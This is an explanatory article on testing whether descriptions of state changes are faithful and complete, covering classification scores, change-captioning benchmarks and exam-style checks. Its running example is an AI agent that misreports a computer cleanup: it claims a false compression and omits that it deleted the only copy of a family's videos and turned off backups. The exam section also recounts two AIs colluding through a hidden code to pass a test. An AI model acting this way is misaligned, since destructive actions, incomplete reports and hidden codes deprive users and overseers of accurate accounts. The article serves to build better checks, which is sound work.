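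A description can also classify examples correctly without being informative. D5 gives the example "achieves higher scores", which would perfectly separate high-scoring essays from low-scoring ones without explaining how the essays differ. For states, "contains files with later dates" has the same flaw, because the state after the cleanup is always recorded later than the state before it. One remedy is to compare the cleaned-up computers with computers left alone over the same period, so that clocks and phone uploads affect both groups equally. The tester should also remove the agent's own log from the copies, so that the verifier judges the state and not the log.

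#### What has to recur

The test only works if the action happens many times or the tester can repeat it on copies. The changes must also recur in a form that a single sentence can describe. For example, "the only copy of a video folder is gone" can be true of many computers, unlike a description that names one family's folder. The tester can use episodes from a different agent or task only if the description is supposed to hold for those too.

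Each description should make only one claim. Pope and colleagues found that their proposer tended to bundle several differences into a long sentence, because more clues make it easier to tell the versions apart. Such a sentence can pass when only some of its clauses are true, as the researchers acknowledge. Zhong and colleagues avoided this in 2022 by cutting off each proposal at the first comma or full stop. The agent's message to the family makes three true claims and one false one, so it would need four separate tests.

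Even then, the score only describes what the agent tends to do across many cleanups. If backups end up off after 20 cleanups in 100, a family that reads "backups are off" still has to check whether their cleanup was one of the 20. Rare events are even harder to test, because a tester with only one example has none left to hold out after using it to generate the description. Davidov's agent, for instance, deleted the family photographs only once.

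## What a classification score leaves out

A description's accuracy depends only on how often it is true in each group, so differences it fails to mention don't affect the score. High accuracy on held-out examples is therefore good evidence that the description names a real difference, but hardly any evidence that it is complete.

### A perfect score with a difference missing

Suppose a tester has 100 home computers that an agent has cleaned and 100 others that it hasn't touched. The temporary folder is empty on all the cleaned computers and on none of the others, so the description "the temporary folder is empty" has a validity score of 1 and an accuracy of 1. If the agent also turned off automatic backups on every computer it cleaned, both scores are still 1.

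The argument has four steps:

1. Accuracy measures how well a description separates two groups when someone uses it as a sorting rule.
2. Accuracy can't exceed 1.
3. If one difference already separates the groups completely, a rule that also uses a second difference can't separate them any better.
4. A description that omits the second difference therefore scores as high as one that includes it.

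Complete separation also occurs with real data. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell human peer reviews of machine-learning papers from reviews written by language models. One classifier used only countable features of language, such as punctuation marks, function words and parts of speech. In the comparison with GPT-4o, its AUC rounded to 100%, the same as that of a neural network trained on the full text. This score does not show that GPT-4o's reviews differ from human ones only in grammar and punctuation.

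A complete description can have imperfect accuracy. If an agent turns off backups on one computer in five and changes nothing else, "backups are off" describes the whole change, but its accuracy is only 0.60. To interpret that figure, the tester would have to know the best accuracy any rule could reach.

### Rare differences and differences that cancel

Now suppose that on 10 of the 100 cleaned computers the agent deleted the only copy of a video folder, and that nothing similar happened on the other 100. The description "The only copy of a video folder is gone" has a validity score of 0.10 and an accuracy of 0.55. A system that returns its highest-scoring descriptions will list the one about temporary files first and may omit the one about the videos.

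By the family's values, the two differences are equally important on average, since the temporary files are worth +1 on every computer and the videos are worth −10 on one computer in ten. If the videos were worth −1,000, the accuracy would still be 0.55, because it depends on how many households lost a folder, not on what the folder was worth.

A tester who checked for missing videos would probably notice the loss, since a gap of 10 in 100 against none in 100 would arise by chance about once in 1,300 tries. If only three computers were affected, the gap would arise by chance about once in eight tries. But a proposer has to suggest the description before it can be tested. The 2022 system showed its proposer five samples from each group, and five computers drawn at random from the cleaned ones would include none of the affected ten more than half the time. In the D5 study, Zhong and colleagues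 raised the number to as many as 25 per group. A sample of 25 would usually include two or three of the affected computers, which a proposer could easily take for oddities.

The D5 researchers also chose the samples so that no single word appeared much more often on one side, because they didn't want the proposer to report simple word counts. This makes sense for essays and reviews, but on a computer, a change from "on" to "off" in one line of a settings file may be the most important difference.

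Even a very common difference can score zero. Suppose backups were on in half of the households and a faulty agent reversed the setting in every household. Backups would still be on in half of them, so "backups are off" would have a validity score of 0 and an accuracy of 0.50. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* calls this sign reversal, where a difference runs in opposite directions in different subgroups and so disappears from the total. Comparing each computer with its own earlier copy, and counting changes in both directions, would reveal it.

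### Correlated stand-ins

Some descriptions name something that accompanies the important difference rather than the difference itself. For example, the backup program's icon might turn grey when backups are off. "The backup icon is grey" is then true of the same computers as "backups are off", but a family could easily take it for a cosmetic change. If two descriptions disagree on at most 2% of the examples in each group, their accuracies can differ by at most 0.02, even if their meanings are very different.

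In 2022, Zhong and colleagues gave correlated descriptions a separate grade, with the example of "people needs shelter" in place of "there is an earthquake". Their best system produced nothing closer than a correlated description for 7 of their 54 tasks. That number rose to 21 when the proposer could only choose from the 302 descriptions they had written as training material. The verifier ranks only the candidates it receives, so when the right description isn't among them, a correlated one can easily come first.

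The D5 paper acknowledges a related limit. Its system found that women's accounts of happy moments mention children or family more often than men's do. The paper notes that this may not mean family plays a larger part in women's relationships, since women might mention people of every kind more often. The measure doesn't test whether a named difference is causally connected to how the groups arose. This matters to anyone trying to fix a problem, because reversing a difference that didn't cause it, such as the change in the icon's colour, won't restart the backups.

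### The synthetic D5 benchmark

Zhong and colleagues built 300 artificial problems for the D5 study to measure how often a system finds the relevant difference when a more obvious one is present. They had language models write roughly 54,000 texts that varied in topic, genre and language, such as a rap in French about a sports team recruiting athletes. Each problem compared two groups of ten texts. In a typical problem, group A might be entirely in English and group B entirely in French, with most of A about sport and most of B about art. The user's goal was to learn how the topics differed, so the right answer was "is sports-related".

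The irrelevant difference always separated the groups completely. The relevant one held in 60%, 80% or 100% of the texts, with the share chosen at random, so in about a third of the problems it was as strong as the irrelevant one. The researchers tested GPT-4 as the proposer with and without the goal. They also compared returning the verifier's highest-scoring proposal with returning a random one. Another model judged whether the returned proposal was equivalent to the correct answer.

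| | Goal stated | Goal withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier picks the best proposal | 27% | 15% |
| Random proposal | 8% | 5% |

The success rate is low partly because the grading was strict. When similar answers also counted, the 27% rose to 53% and the 5% to 24%. On a version built from real *New York Times* articles, which varied in topic and location, GPT-4 reached 55% with both aids and 16% with neither. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would probably do better at proposing topics.

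A better model wouldn't change the central feature of the benchmark, however, which is that it counts "is in English" as wrong even though the description is faithful and perfectly accurate. No system could learn from the texts alone that the user wanted topics and not languages. The researchers illustrate this with naive Bayes, a simple statistical method that finds the words most useful for telling two groups apart. Given an English group and a German group that also differed in topic, it returned words such as "the" and "die", a German article.

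A stated goal helps when the reader knows in advance what kind of difference to ask about, but few people would think to ask about their backup settings after a cleanup.

### Fitting several descriptions together

One response is to ask for a set of descriptions that together cover the difference. Scoring each description separately is a poor way to build such a set, because two versions of the same finding both score well. For one pair of review collections, D5 returned two descriptions of complaints about rude staff that differed mainly in wording, and the researchers say their evaluation does not reward diversity.

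They also ran a small preliminary exercise in which they wrote their own descriptions for between 30 and 50 pairs of text groups and compared them with GPT-3's. They wrote two to four valid descriptions per pair, and GPT-3 produced four to six, about a third of which were variations on another. For nearly every pair, the model found a difference that the humans had missed, and for roughly a third of the pairs, the humans found one that the model had missed. Neither list was complete, even though the humans and the model saw only a few sentences from each group.

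Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, choose the descriptions jointly. A verifier first judges whether each description is true of each text. A logistic regression, a standard method for predicting group membership from several features at once, then gives each description a weight. The usefulness of description k is the amount by which the prediction gets worse without it:

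usefulness(k) = loss without k − loss with all descriptions,

where the loss measures how badly the regression predicts the groups. The procedure drops the least useful description and searches for a replacement that improves on what the others already predict. The search first finds a numerical pattern that helps the prediction, then asks a language model to put the pattern into words. After ten rounds it stops. A paraphrase of another description adds almost nothing to the prediction, so the procedure tends to remove it.

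The researchers tested this on 5,000 news articles in 20 classes. Each class combined a topic, a location and a language, such as English-language articles about sport in Japan. They used F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, to measure how well the recovered descriptions matched the twelve true ones. The full method scored 0.73, compared with 0.58 without the rounds of replacement and 0.51 for just asking a language model for descriptions. The researchers note that the final descriptions are still sometimes redundant, and some are broader than the real ones. On a collection of encyclopaedia entries, the method used "a specific species of plant or animal" for what should have been two separate categories.

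The test suited joint fitting because no single attribute could distinguish all 20 classes. Knowing an article's language, for instance, only narrowed it down to the classes in that language. A comparison of states usually has just two groups, before and after. Suppose the temporary folder is empty and backups are off on every cleaned computer and on no other. Either description then predicts the groups perfectly without the other. Removing one doesn't lower accuracy, so both have a usefulness of zero, and nothing in the procedure favors keeping the description of the backups. Joint fitting reduces repetition, but once accuracy is perfect, another description can't raise it.

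### Holding the described difference fixed

A tester can also check whether the groups still differ once the described difference is accounted for. Suppose another agent has cleaned 100 computers, and a tester compares them with 100 that the agent hasn't touched. The description "there are no duplicate photos" is true of 90 of the cleaned computers and 10 of the others, whose owners never had any duplicates. Its accuracy is 0.90, which looks good.

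Now set aside every computer that still has duplicates. The remaining 100 computers all fit the description equally well. If the missing duplicates were the whole difference between the groups, nobody could tell which of these 100 computers the agent had cleaned. In symbols,

P(group | state, D) = P(group | D),

where D records whether the description is true of the state. To test this, someone trains an unrestricted classifier, which may use anything in the state and doesn't have to explain itself, and scores it on held-out computers. Suppose it finds this pattern:

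| Computers without duplicate photos | Cleaned | Not cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Backups off | 54 | 0 |
| Backups on | 36 | 10 |

The classifier labels a computer "cleaned" if its backups are off. It is right about 54 of the 90 cleaned computers, or 60%, and about all 10 of the others. Balanced accuracy is the average of these two rates, (0.60 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.80, and would be about 0.50 if the description had missed nothing. Plain accuracy is misleading because the groups are so unequal. Labelling every computer "cleaned" would be right 90% of the time without using any information, while the classifier is right only 64% of the time. If backups had nothing to do with the cleanup, all 54 computers with backups off would fall in the cleaned group by chance about once in 4,000 tries, so the description is missing something.

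The classifier's accuracy doesn't show what is missing. A proposer has to look at the remaining 100 computers and suggest "backups are off", and then the tester repeats the procedure with both differences held fixed. The data soon runs short, because five yes-or-no descriptions produce 32 combinations, with an average of about six of the 200 computers in each.

*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* has statistical tools for a very similar problem. In its example, mentions of national parks can predict a US politician's party because public land is unevenly distributed among the states, although the parks themselves aren't a partisan issue. The researcher names a background factor, called a covariate, and the method looks for differences within subgroups of texts that share the same value of it. It subtracts each subgroup's average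 from the data, so that only differences inside subgroups remain, and gives small subgroups extra weight. A tester could use an earlier description as the covariate.

The paper tested the method on summaries of bills from the US Congress, with planted differences in topics that were rare in one of the groups. At the most uneven setting, the recovered descriptions had an average F1 of 0.53, compared with 0.23 for the same kind of selection without covariates. Subtracting averages assumes that a difference runs in the same direction in every subgroup. For differences that reverse direction between subgroups, the paper uses a second method, which estimates a separate effect for each subgroup but becomes unreliable when a subgroup is small.

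#### Where the test fails

This test can't detect an omitted difference that always occurs together with a described one. Suppose backups are off on every computer without duplicates and on everywhere else. All 100 computers that fit the description have their backups off, whichever group they belong to. The classifier can't tell the groups apart, so its balanced accuracy is about 0.50 and the description appears complete even though it omits the backup difference. If the description separates the groups perfectly, the test can't be run, because every computer that fits the description is in the same group.

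More examples of the same kind won't separate the two differences. The tester needs states in which one occurs without the other, and may have to create them. For example, the tester could copy the untouched computers, delete the duplicates by hand, and compare these copies with the computers the agent cleaned. Backups would be on in the copies and off on the agent's computers.

Rare differences also remain hard to find. If the video folder is gone from 9 of the 90 cleaned computers and from none of the 10 others, balanced accuracy is only 0.55. If nine of the 100 computers lost the folder at random, all nine would be in the cleaned group more than a third of the time, so this result is not good evidence that cleaning removes the folder.

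The test can also be too sensitive. A classifier that can use file dates or the agent's log will be almost perfectly accurate however good the description is, so the tester has to decide which measurements the classifier may use. Even then, it may pick up a difference that no family would care about.

### How much of a classifier's accuracy descriptions recover

Some recent studies compare an unrestricted classifier with one that uses only features with verbal descriptions. The gap between their scores gives a rough idea of how much predictive information the descriptions miss.

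Dugan and colleagues studied a neural network trained to detect machine-written text. They used sparse autoencoders to break its internal activity into features, and had a language model describe each feature in at most 20 words. The same language model then had to predict, from the description alone, how strongly the feature would respond to each of 50 documents. They kept only features for which the correlation between predicted and actual responses was at least 0.7. On held-out texts from the same collection, a simple classifier using these features had an F1 of 0.968, compared with 0.980 for the original network.

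So the described features recovered nearly all of the network's accuracy. But on a test set with a different mix of texts, the network's F1 fell to 0.752, and the F1 of the classifier built from those features fell to 0.754. A third classifier, built from described features of the same network before it was trained as a detector, reached 0.922 on that test set. The network had evidently either not learned differences that carry over to new texts or stopped using them. A set of descriptions can therefore match a classifier's score and still omit every difference the classifier does not use.

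Recovery is lower where the groups are harder to tell apart. Movva, Milli and colleagues (*What's In My Human Feedback?*, 2026) used descriptions of how two chatbot answers differed to predict which one people had preferred. The predictions reached an average AUC of 0.672, against 0.766 for a neural network. By their calculation, the descriptions achieved 67% of the network's improvement over guessing.

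Both figures probably overstate how much the descriptions convey, because the classifiers use the numerical strength of each feature, not its description. Movva and colleagues say that a short text rarely captures everything a feature responds to. A stricter measurement would have a verifier judge every example using only the descriptions, then train the classifier on those judgements, as the joint-fitting method does.

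Measuring how much variation descriptions cover, instead of how accurately they classify, gives a very different impression. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had language models name 10 or 15 dimensions along which options differ, such as how emotional a film is or how floral a wine smells. These dimensions covered 14–17% of the variation between options in a language model's numerical encoding for moral dilemmas, films and wines, and 6% for chatbot answers. Part of the shortfall comes from using so few dimensions. Even the best possible set of the same size, chosen only to cover variation and with no need for names, would have covered only about two to seven times as much.

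The reader may not need the other 83% or more. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State, probably for its small classes and focus on the liberal arts. Brown also comes earlier in the alphabet, but a description could leave that out without affecting the student's choice.

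## Checking the description of a single pair of states

When a change happens only once, like the loss of Davidov's photographs, the tester has only the states before and after the action (the before-state and after-state) and the description. The tester can run four tests using only these.

| Test | What happens | Finds false claims? | Finds omissions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| List comparison | A checker matches the description with a list of the real changes | Yes, if the list is complete | Yes, for changes on the list |
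| Selection | A reader uses the description to pick the true after-state from similar ones | If an alternative fits the false claim | If an alternative lacks the omitted change |
| Question answering | A reader uses the description to answer questions about the after-state | If a question concerns the claim | If a question concerns the omitted change |
| Reconstruction | A reader rebuilds the after-state from the before-state and the description | Yes, if the final comparison covers them | Yes, on the same condition |

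### Comparing the description with a list of changes

A program can compare two saved copies of a disk and list every file and setting that differs. Version control gives programmers a similar list of the lines that a change added and removed. In a simulator, testers can make the changes themselves, so they know the list in advance.

Much of the experience with such lists comes from image change captioning, in which a model sees two pictures of a scene and describes what has changed. Harsh Jhamtani and Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick released the first dataset for this task, Spot-the-Diff, in 2018. It has 13,192 pairs of pictures from surveillance videos, with descriptions written by people, according to *Imagine How To Change* (2026). Every pair contains at least one real change, so a model trained on these pairs never learns to report that nothing changed.

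*Robust Change Captioning* (Park, Darrell and Rohrbach, 2019) added pairs in which no object changed. Its dataset, CLEVR-Change, shows computer-generated scenes of simple objects such as blocks and spheres. For each of 39,803 "before" images, a program rendered two "after" images. In one, only the camera position or the lighting differed. In the other, the program also changed an object's colour or texture, or added, removed or moved an object. Because the program had made these changes itself, it could write exact captions from templates, such as "the small block changed its location". When only the camera or the lighting differed, the right caption was "nothing has changed".

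CIDEr measures how closely a caption's wording matches the reference captions. A simple captioner that subtracted one picture from the other, pixel by pixel, scored 98 on CIDEr for the pairs without a real change but only 36 for the others. A captioner that learned which parts of each picture to focus on scored 109 and 90, respectively. The 98 overstates the simple captioner's ability, because every correct caption for the pairs without a real change is a version of "nothing has changed".

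In the paper's *Supplementary Material*, the researchers also identified the type of change named in each generated sentence and compared it with the planted type. This comparison checks the claim rather than its wording, but a sentence can name the right type of change and the wrong object. *MinCU* (2026), a newer benchmark, therefore also requires the model to draw a box around the change in both images.

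Treating a camera move as no change is a decision about which differences matter. *VDiff-Bench* (Wan, Zheng and Chang, 2026) shows a CLEVR-Change example in which Gemini 3.5 described every difference, including a change of camera angle that the official captions leave out. A checker who relies on those captions would mark the correct remark about the camera as an error. Which changes matter also depends on the kind of state. *Beyond Pixel Diffs* (2026), which covers screenshots of two versions of a web page, notes that a meaningful change on a web page differs from one in a photograph or a satellite image.

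### Why shared words are a poor measure

For years, researchers scored change captions with measures such as BLEU and CIDEr, which count the words and short phrases a caption shares with a reference caption. Suppose the reference for the family's computer is "automatic backups are now off". The false description "automatic backups are now on" shares four of its five words with the reference, while the true description "the computer no longer copies files every night" shares none.

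Word overlap also does little to reveal omissions, because the reference is usually short. In most of the older datasets, a reference mentions only one or two changes, so a description that matches it loses no points for leaving out the others. Some newer references have the same limit. *VLM-SubtleBench* (2026), for example, had people write captions for 1,200 image pairs and instructed them to identify at least one difference.

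*DiffCap-Bench* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly such scores can rank models. On an older dataset of edited photographs, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.7% on BLEU, while a system trained on that dataset scored 33.9%. Gemini 3 Pro also scored below two versions of InternVL3.5, a much weaker model, and the smaller version outscored the larger one. The main reason was style, since current models tend to answer in bullet points, which share few phrases with a one-sentence reference.

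Their own benchmark replaces the reference sentence with a list of changes. Three models described 1,075 pairs of images, and software split the descriptions into single claims. Human experts kept the true claims, corrected those that were nearly right, rejected invented ones, set aside those that nobody could settle, and added any missing changes they noticed. The lists contain 6,713 differences, an average of 6.25 per pair.

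A judge model then checks each new description against the list. It counts the listed differences that the description gets right and those that it mentions but gets wrong. Then it goes through the description and counts invented differences. Recall and precision work as in the disk-space example, and wrong and invented differences both lower precision. The hallucination rate is the number of invented differences divided by the number on the list, which is 1/5 for the agent's message to the family.

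| Model | Recall | Precision | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.9% | 93.6% | 2.6% |
| GPT 5.2 | 70.5% | 85.2% | 12.0% |
| Kimi 2.5 with reasoning | 71.9% | 81.6% | 18.9% |
| Kimi 2.5 without reasoning | 71.8% | 76.0% | 37.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 51.1% | 60.0% | 62.6% |

Newer models would probably do better, but the table shows that a model can make few errors of one kind and many of the other. Gemini 3 Pro invented almost nothing but still missed nearly a quarter of the differences. Reasoning before answering halved Kimi's inventions but didn't change its recall. In the Qwen3VL family, the larger model both found and invented more differences than the smaller one. Performance also varied widely between kinds of change, which the averages don't show. GPT 5.2 had an F1 of 91.5% on changes of composition, such as cropping, and 30.0% on changes of facial expression.

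To check the judge, Wei and colleagues had experts assess six models on 100 image pairs. The experts' and the judge's rankings by F1 differed only in the order of two neighbouring models, a rank correlation of 0.94. This supports using the judge to compare models, but is little evidence that its verdict on any one description is right. Gemini 3 Pro was also one of the three models that drafted the lists, which may inflate its recall. A difference that neither the models nor the experts noticed isn't on the list, so a description isn't penalised for omitting it.

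An incomplete list can also make a true claim look invented. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a judge compares an image caption with a reference caption and sorts the discrepancies into contradictions, extra information and missing facts. It then checks the contradictions and extra information against the image, so that true additions are not penalized. However, it can detect that the caption omits a fact only if the reference contains that fact.

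### Descriptions of code changes

Every software change comes with an exact list of what was altered, yet models still describe changes wrongly. In *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025) trained three models to write commit messages, which tell other programmers what a change does, and review comments, which point out problems with it. They labelled 1,596 of the outputs by hand.

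Hallucinations appeared in 14% to 22% of the commit messages, depending on the model, and in 43% to 47% of the review comments. One commit message described a fix for "protocol version 3" when the new code applied only to versions below 3. One review comment proposed renaming something that didn't appear in the change. *HalluJudge* (2026) gives an example that could waste more of a programmer's time, in which a comment warns of a database security hole in a change unrelated to databases.

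The models that Liu and colleagues tested had at most eight billion parameters, so their hallucination rates don't carry over to current systems. The finding that automatic measures are unreliable guides to hallucination probably does. The model with the highest BLEU score on review comments also had the highest hallucination rate, 47%. Liu and colleagues tried 26 automatic measures for detecting hallucinations, including word overlap and the model's own confidence. The best single measure reached an AUC of 0.57 on review comments and 0.62 on commit messages, where 0.50 is equivalent to guessing. Combinations of measures reached 0.69 and 0.75.

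These figures cover false claims only. The annotators accepted an output if it meant the same as the human text or was at least consistent with the code, so a message that truthfully described half of a change could pass. A list of changed lines is exact, but someone still has to work out what the lines do, and even false claims were hard to agree on. After two rounds of practice, the two annotators' agreement on commit messages was 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion.

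### Noticing removed text

One way to describe how two states differ is to give a model both and ask it to list the differences. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested a very simple version of this task in *AbsenceBench*. They removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, sequences of numbers and proposed code changes, then gave the model the original and the shortened version and asked it to name the missing lines. The 4,302 tasks averaged about 5,000 tokens of input.

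The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 of 71%, and no model got above 40% on code changes. The difficulty was specific to removal. Three of the models found foreign lines inserted into the text with an F1 of about 99.5% in poems and at least 86% in code.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models look up earlier parts of a text, because a deleted line, unlike an inserted one, leaves nothing to look up. To test this, they put a marker wherever a line was missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's F1 rose from 36% to 65% on code changes and from 74% to 87% on poems. This fits the explanation, but the marker also makes the task easier by showing where lines are missing.

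Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests that one missing folder among thousands would be hard to catch when checking a cleanup. The researchers guess that neighbouring gaps are easier to report because the model can copy out a whole missing passage.

The models in this experiment date from early 2025, and current ones may find the task easy. Fu and colleagues warn that success on their test wouldn't prove much, since it covers only literal deletion and not, say, a missing step in an argument. A simple program can find every deleted line, so testers don't need a language model for literal comparison. The result matters more for judges, because a judge that receives a list and a description and must say in one go what the description leaves out faces much the same task as these models. If the judge instead looks for each item in the description, one at a time, it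 has the item's text to attend to even when the description omits it.

### Picking the true after-state

List comparison needs a checker who can match every claim with an item. In a selection test, the tester gives a reader the before-state, the description and several possible after-states, only one of which is real. If the reader can't pick the real one, the description is flawed.

Suppose the reader knows how the family's computer looked before the cleanup and has the agent's original message. The tester shows the reader two versions of the computer after the cleanup, the real one and a copy that differs from it in one respect.

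| In the altered copy | The reader picks | What this reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The temporary files are still there | The real state | No fault |
| The videos are still there | The altered copy | The message omits the loss of the videos |
| Backups are still on | The altered copy | The message omits the change to backups |
| The documents are compressed | The altered copy | The claim about compression is false |
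| The desktop picture is different | The real state | No fault |

The reader assumes that whatever the message leaves out stayed the same, so the omissions here produce wrong answers, not just guesses. When the copies differ only in the videos, a reader who assumed nothing would have to guess and would be right half the time.

The altered copies determine which faults the test can find. If the tester never makes a copy in which the backups are on, leaving out the claim about backups doesn't affect the score. Alternatives that differ too much are also useless. If they came from other households, the reader would recognise the family's computer by its files and hardly need the message.

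Wan and colleagues built a benchmark that reverses this test. The model sees two images and picks the true description from four options. Two of the alternatives are almost right, made by assigning the real change to a nearby object, reversing its direction or swapping one attribute for another. The last option is always that there is no difference. In one question, a small bird near the top of the picture has vanished, but three of the models chose the statement that the birds to the left of a plane were missing.

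The benchmark has 1,756 questions in ten categories, and the 11 models scored between 36% and 90%. Grok 4.3 correctly answered 96% of the questions about motion, 15% of those about texture and 5% of those about noise or resolution. A test with only motion questions would have ranked Grok 4.3 near the top and would not have shown that it overlooked changes in texture. The best score on questions about objects appearing or disappearing was 79.6%, lower than the best score in any other category. This is consistent with AbsenceBench, though the category includes added objects as well as missing ones.

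Near misses also reveal errors that easier alternatives would not. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model overall, wrongly chose "no difference" in 1.6% of the questions and a near miss in 8.3%, so most of its errors would have disappeared if "no difference" had been the only alternative.

Alternatives can also reveal the answer. The researchers tried a rule that used only the capital letters and punctuation in the four options. It picked the right answer in 58% of the questions about position and 61% of those about objects appearing or disappearing. Someone who knew only that "no difference" was always wrong would get 33% by guessing. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given the images, scored below the punctuation rule in both categories. With computers, file dates could reveal the real state, because an altered copy has at least one file that the tester edited later. The tester should put the real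 state through the same editing steps and reset the dates in both.

Every pair in this benchmark contains a change, so it can't test whether a model reports a change when there is none. CLEVR-Change can test this because it includes pairs in which only the camera or the lighting differs.

### Answering questions from the description

Asking questions takes less work than building whole after-states. A reader who has the before-state and the description should be able to say whether the holiday videos are still on the disk and whether the computer makes backups. The tester looks up the right answers in the after-state. Both omissions in the agent's message and the false claim about the documents would lead to wrong answers, but only if the tester asks about them.

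*True understanding comes from passing exams*, the post in which Armstrong proposed measuring understanding by an exam, sets out a procedure for harder cases, where the facts are beyond the reader's comprehension. It uses two AIs and a human:

1. Both AIs start with the same beliefs about the subject.
2. The exam has a vast set of yes-or-no questions, and under those beliefs each is about equally likely to have either answer. The set also contains the negation of every question, so exactly half of the right answers are "yes".
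3. The first AI receives further evidence and explains to the human what it has learned.
4. Chance picks one question. The second AI, which has neither seen the evidence nor had any contact with the human, rephrases the question in words that the human can understand.
5. The human answers, and both AIs earn a reward if the answer is right.

One question is enough because the first AI can't know which one it will be. If there were only a few possible questions, it could drill the human in the answers, but nobody can memorise billions of answers. The negations make it pointless to teach the human always to say "no". The second AI must not know the answer, because otherwise it could slip it into the wording. To save time, Armstrong would hold the exam only occasionally and without warning.

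On the family's computer, the original question might be whether the enabled flag of the scheduled snapshot job is 1, which the second AI would rephrase as "Are automatic backups on?" A commenter on the post doubted that there are many subjects for which a machine can generate endless formal questions that people understand only after rephrasing. Computer settings seem to be one such subject. Armstrong's procedure doesn't need the second AI when people already understand the original questions, such as "Is this folder still there?"

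For state differences, the requirement of even odds rules out questions about unlikely changes. Before the cleanup, anyone would have thought it very unlikely that the agent would delete the only copy of the videos, so an exam that follows the requirement can't ask about them and can't reveal the omission. Dropping the requirement and keeping the negations doesn't help much, since most things on the computer stay the same. A reader who assumes that nothing changed will correctly answer both "Is this folder still there?" and "Is this folder gone?" for every untouched folder. A tester with an exact list can instead draw half of the questions from things that changed and half from things that didn't.

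#### The hidden code

Another objection in the comments is that the AIs could get the human through the exam without the human understanding anything. The first AI compresses its knowledge into a short code and has the human memorise it, for example as a row of objects in an imaginary palace. The second AI, which shares the code, then turns a question about proteins into "Is the third object in the palace a warm colour?", which the human answers correctly without learning anything about proteins.

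Armstrong first replied that the second AI receives no information from the human and so can't read the code. The commenter's version avoids this problem, because the second AI only has to tell the human how to read the code. Armstrong then conceded that the trick could work if the human is willing and does better with a memory palace than with real understanding. He called it brittle, since both AIs need to know the exact sequence, and thought testers might break it by making the AIs less certain of each other. He couldn't say whether memorised data would outperform something like real understanding when there are more than a billion possible questions.

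If the answers all follow from a few facts, a short code can carry those facts, but so can a short plain description. The exam can't distinguish the two, because it scores right answers the same however the human reaches them. If the answers are independent of each other, no human can remember enough of them in either form. When people already understand the questions, a simple defence is for a person to fix the wording in advance, so that no second AI can make the questions refer to a palace. A describer that knows the wording could still hide a code in its description, but it would have to include instructions for decoding it, which another reader could notice.

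#### How many questions to ask

Let p be the share of all possible questions that the reader would get wrong. The chance of no error in n random questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After n questions without an error, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. A hundred correct answers put it below 3%, and 300 put it below 1%. A single error among 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

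Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, use the same formula in a general account of testing whether a person or machine understands a subject. Their standard requires a good average score, for example 0.7, and a very low rate of ridiculous answers, for example below one in a thousand. Showing that the rate is this low takes about 3,000 questions without a ridiculous answer. No finite number of random questions can show that the rate is exactly zero, because a small enough rate would almost always go undetected.

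A flawed description can easily pass a short test by luck. One that misleads its reader on 1% of questions has a 37% chance of passing a hundred-question test without an error. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need an error rate of about 0.05%, roughly a sixtieth of the 3% upper limit that an error-free test establishes.

The bound also applies only to the set the tester draws from. Suppose the family's disk holds 200,000 files, 40 of them in the lost video folder. If each question asks about one random file, a description that leaves out the folder has an error rate of 0.02%. The tester would need about 15,000 questions for a 95% chance of asking about at least one of the videos. If backups are just one of the 200,000 items, the tester would need about 600,000 questions for the same chance of asking about them.

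Leyton-Brown and Shoham allow some questions to come up more often than others, for instance because they are more important. If the tester draws the family's five changes with probability proportional to the size of their value, each draw has a three in four chance of being about the videos or the backups, and the chance of drawing neither in three draws is under 2%. But only a tester who already has the list of changes and their values can set these probabilities. Someone who suspects an omission can also search for the worst question instead of drawing at random, but then the 3/n bound no longer holds.

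They also point out that an explanation can reduce the number of questions needed, because it implies the answers to many similar ones. For example, "I deleted everything in the temporary folder" answers the same question about thousands of files. The tester can then check that one statement against the after-state and use the random questions elsewhere.

### Rebuilding the after-state

In a reconstruction test, someone takes a copy of the before-state, makes only the changes in the description, and compares the result with the real after-state. Following the agent's message to the family, the rebuilder deletes the duplicates and temporary files and compresses the documents. A program then finds three differences between the rebuilt state and the real one: in the rebuilt state, the documents are smaller, the video folder still exists, and backups are still on. The first difference shows that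 the claim about compression is false, and the other two show what the message omitted, even if nobody thought to ask about videos or backups.

Reconstruction requires a way to compare whole states, and a tester who has one could also use it to list the changes. Unlike checking against a list, reconstruction tests whether the wording is specific enough. For example, "Removed some duplicates" is true and matches an item on the list, but someone rebuilding the state from that description can't tell which photos to delete.

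*Viewpoint Agnostic Change Captioning With Cycle Consistency* (2021) uses a version of this idea to improve captions. A model combines the caption with the "before" image and matches the result with the "after" image. It uses numerical summaries of the images instead of drawing a new picture, so details missing from the summaries can't count against the caption.

An experiment by Wei and colleagues comes closer to real reconstruction. They sampled 300,000 pairs of original and edited images and had five models describe each edit as an instruction. They then trained five copies of an image editor, one on each model's descriptions, to produce the edited image from the original and the instruction. On 500 further pairs, the editor trained on the best descriptions scored 2.98, and the other four scored between 2.11 and 2.21. The editors' ranking almost matched the models' ranking by F1 score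 on the benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

Better descriptions seem to make better instructions, but the evidence is thin. The comparison covered only five models, and four of the editors scored nearly the same. Also, the scores measured how well each editor followed instructions and how natural the results looked, not how much of the real edited image it recovered.

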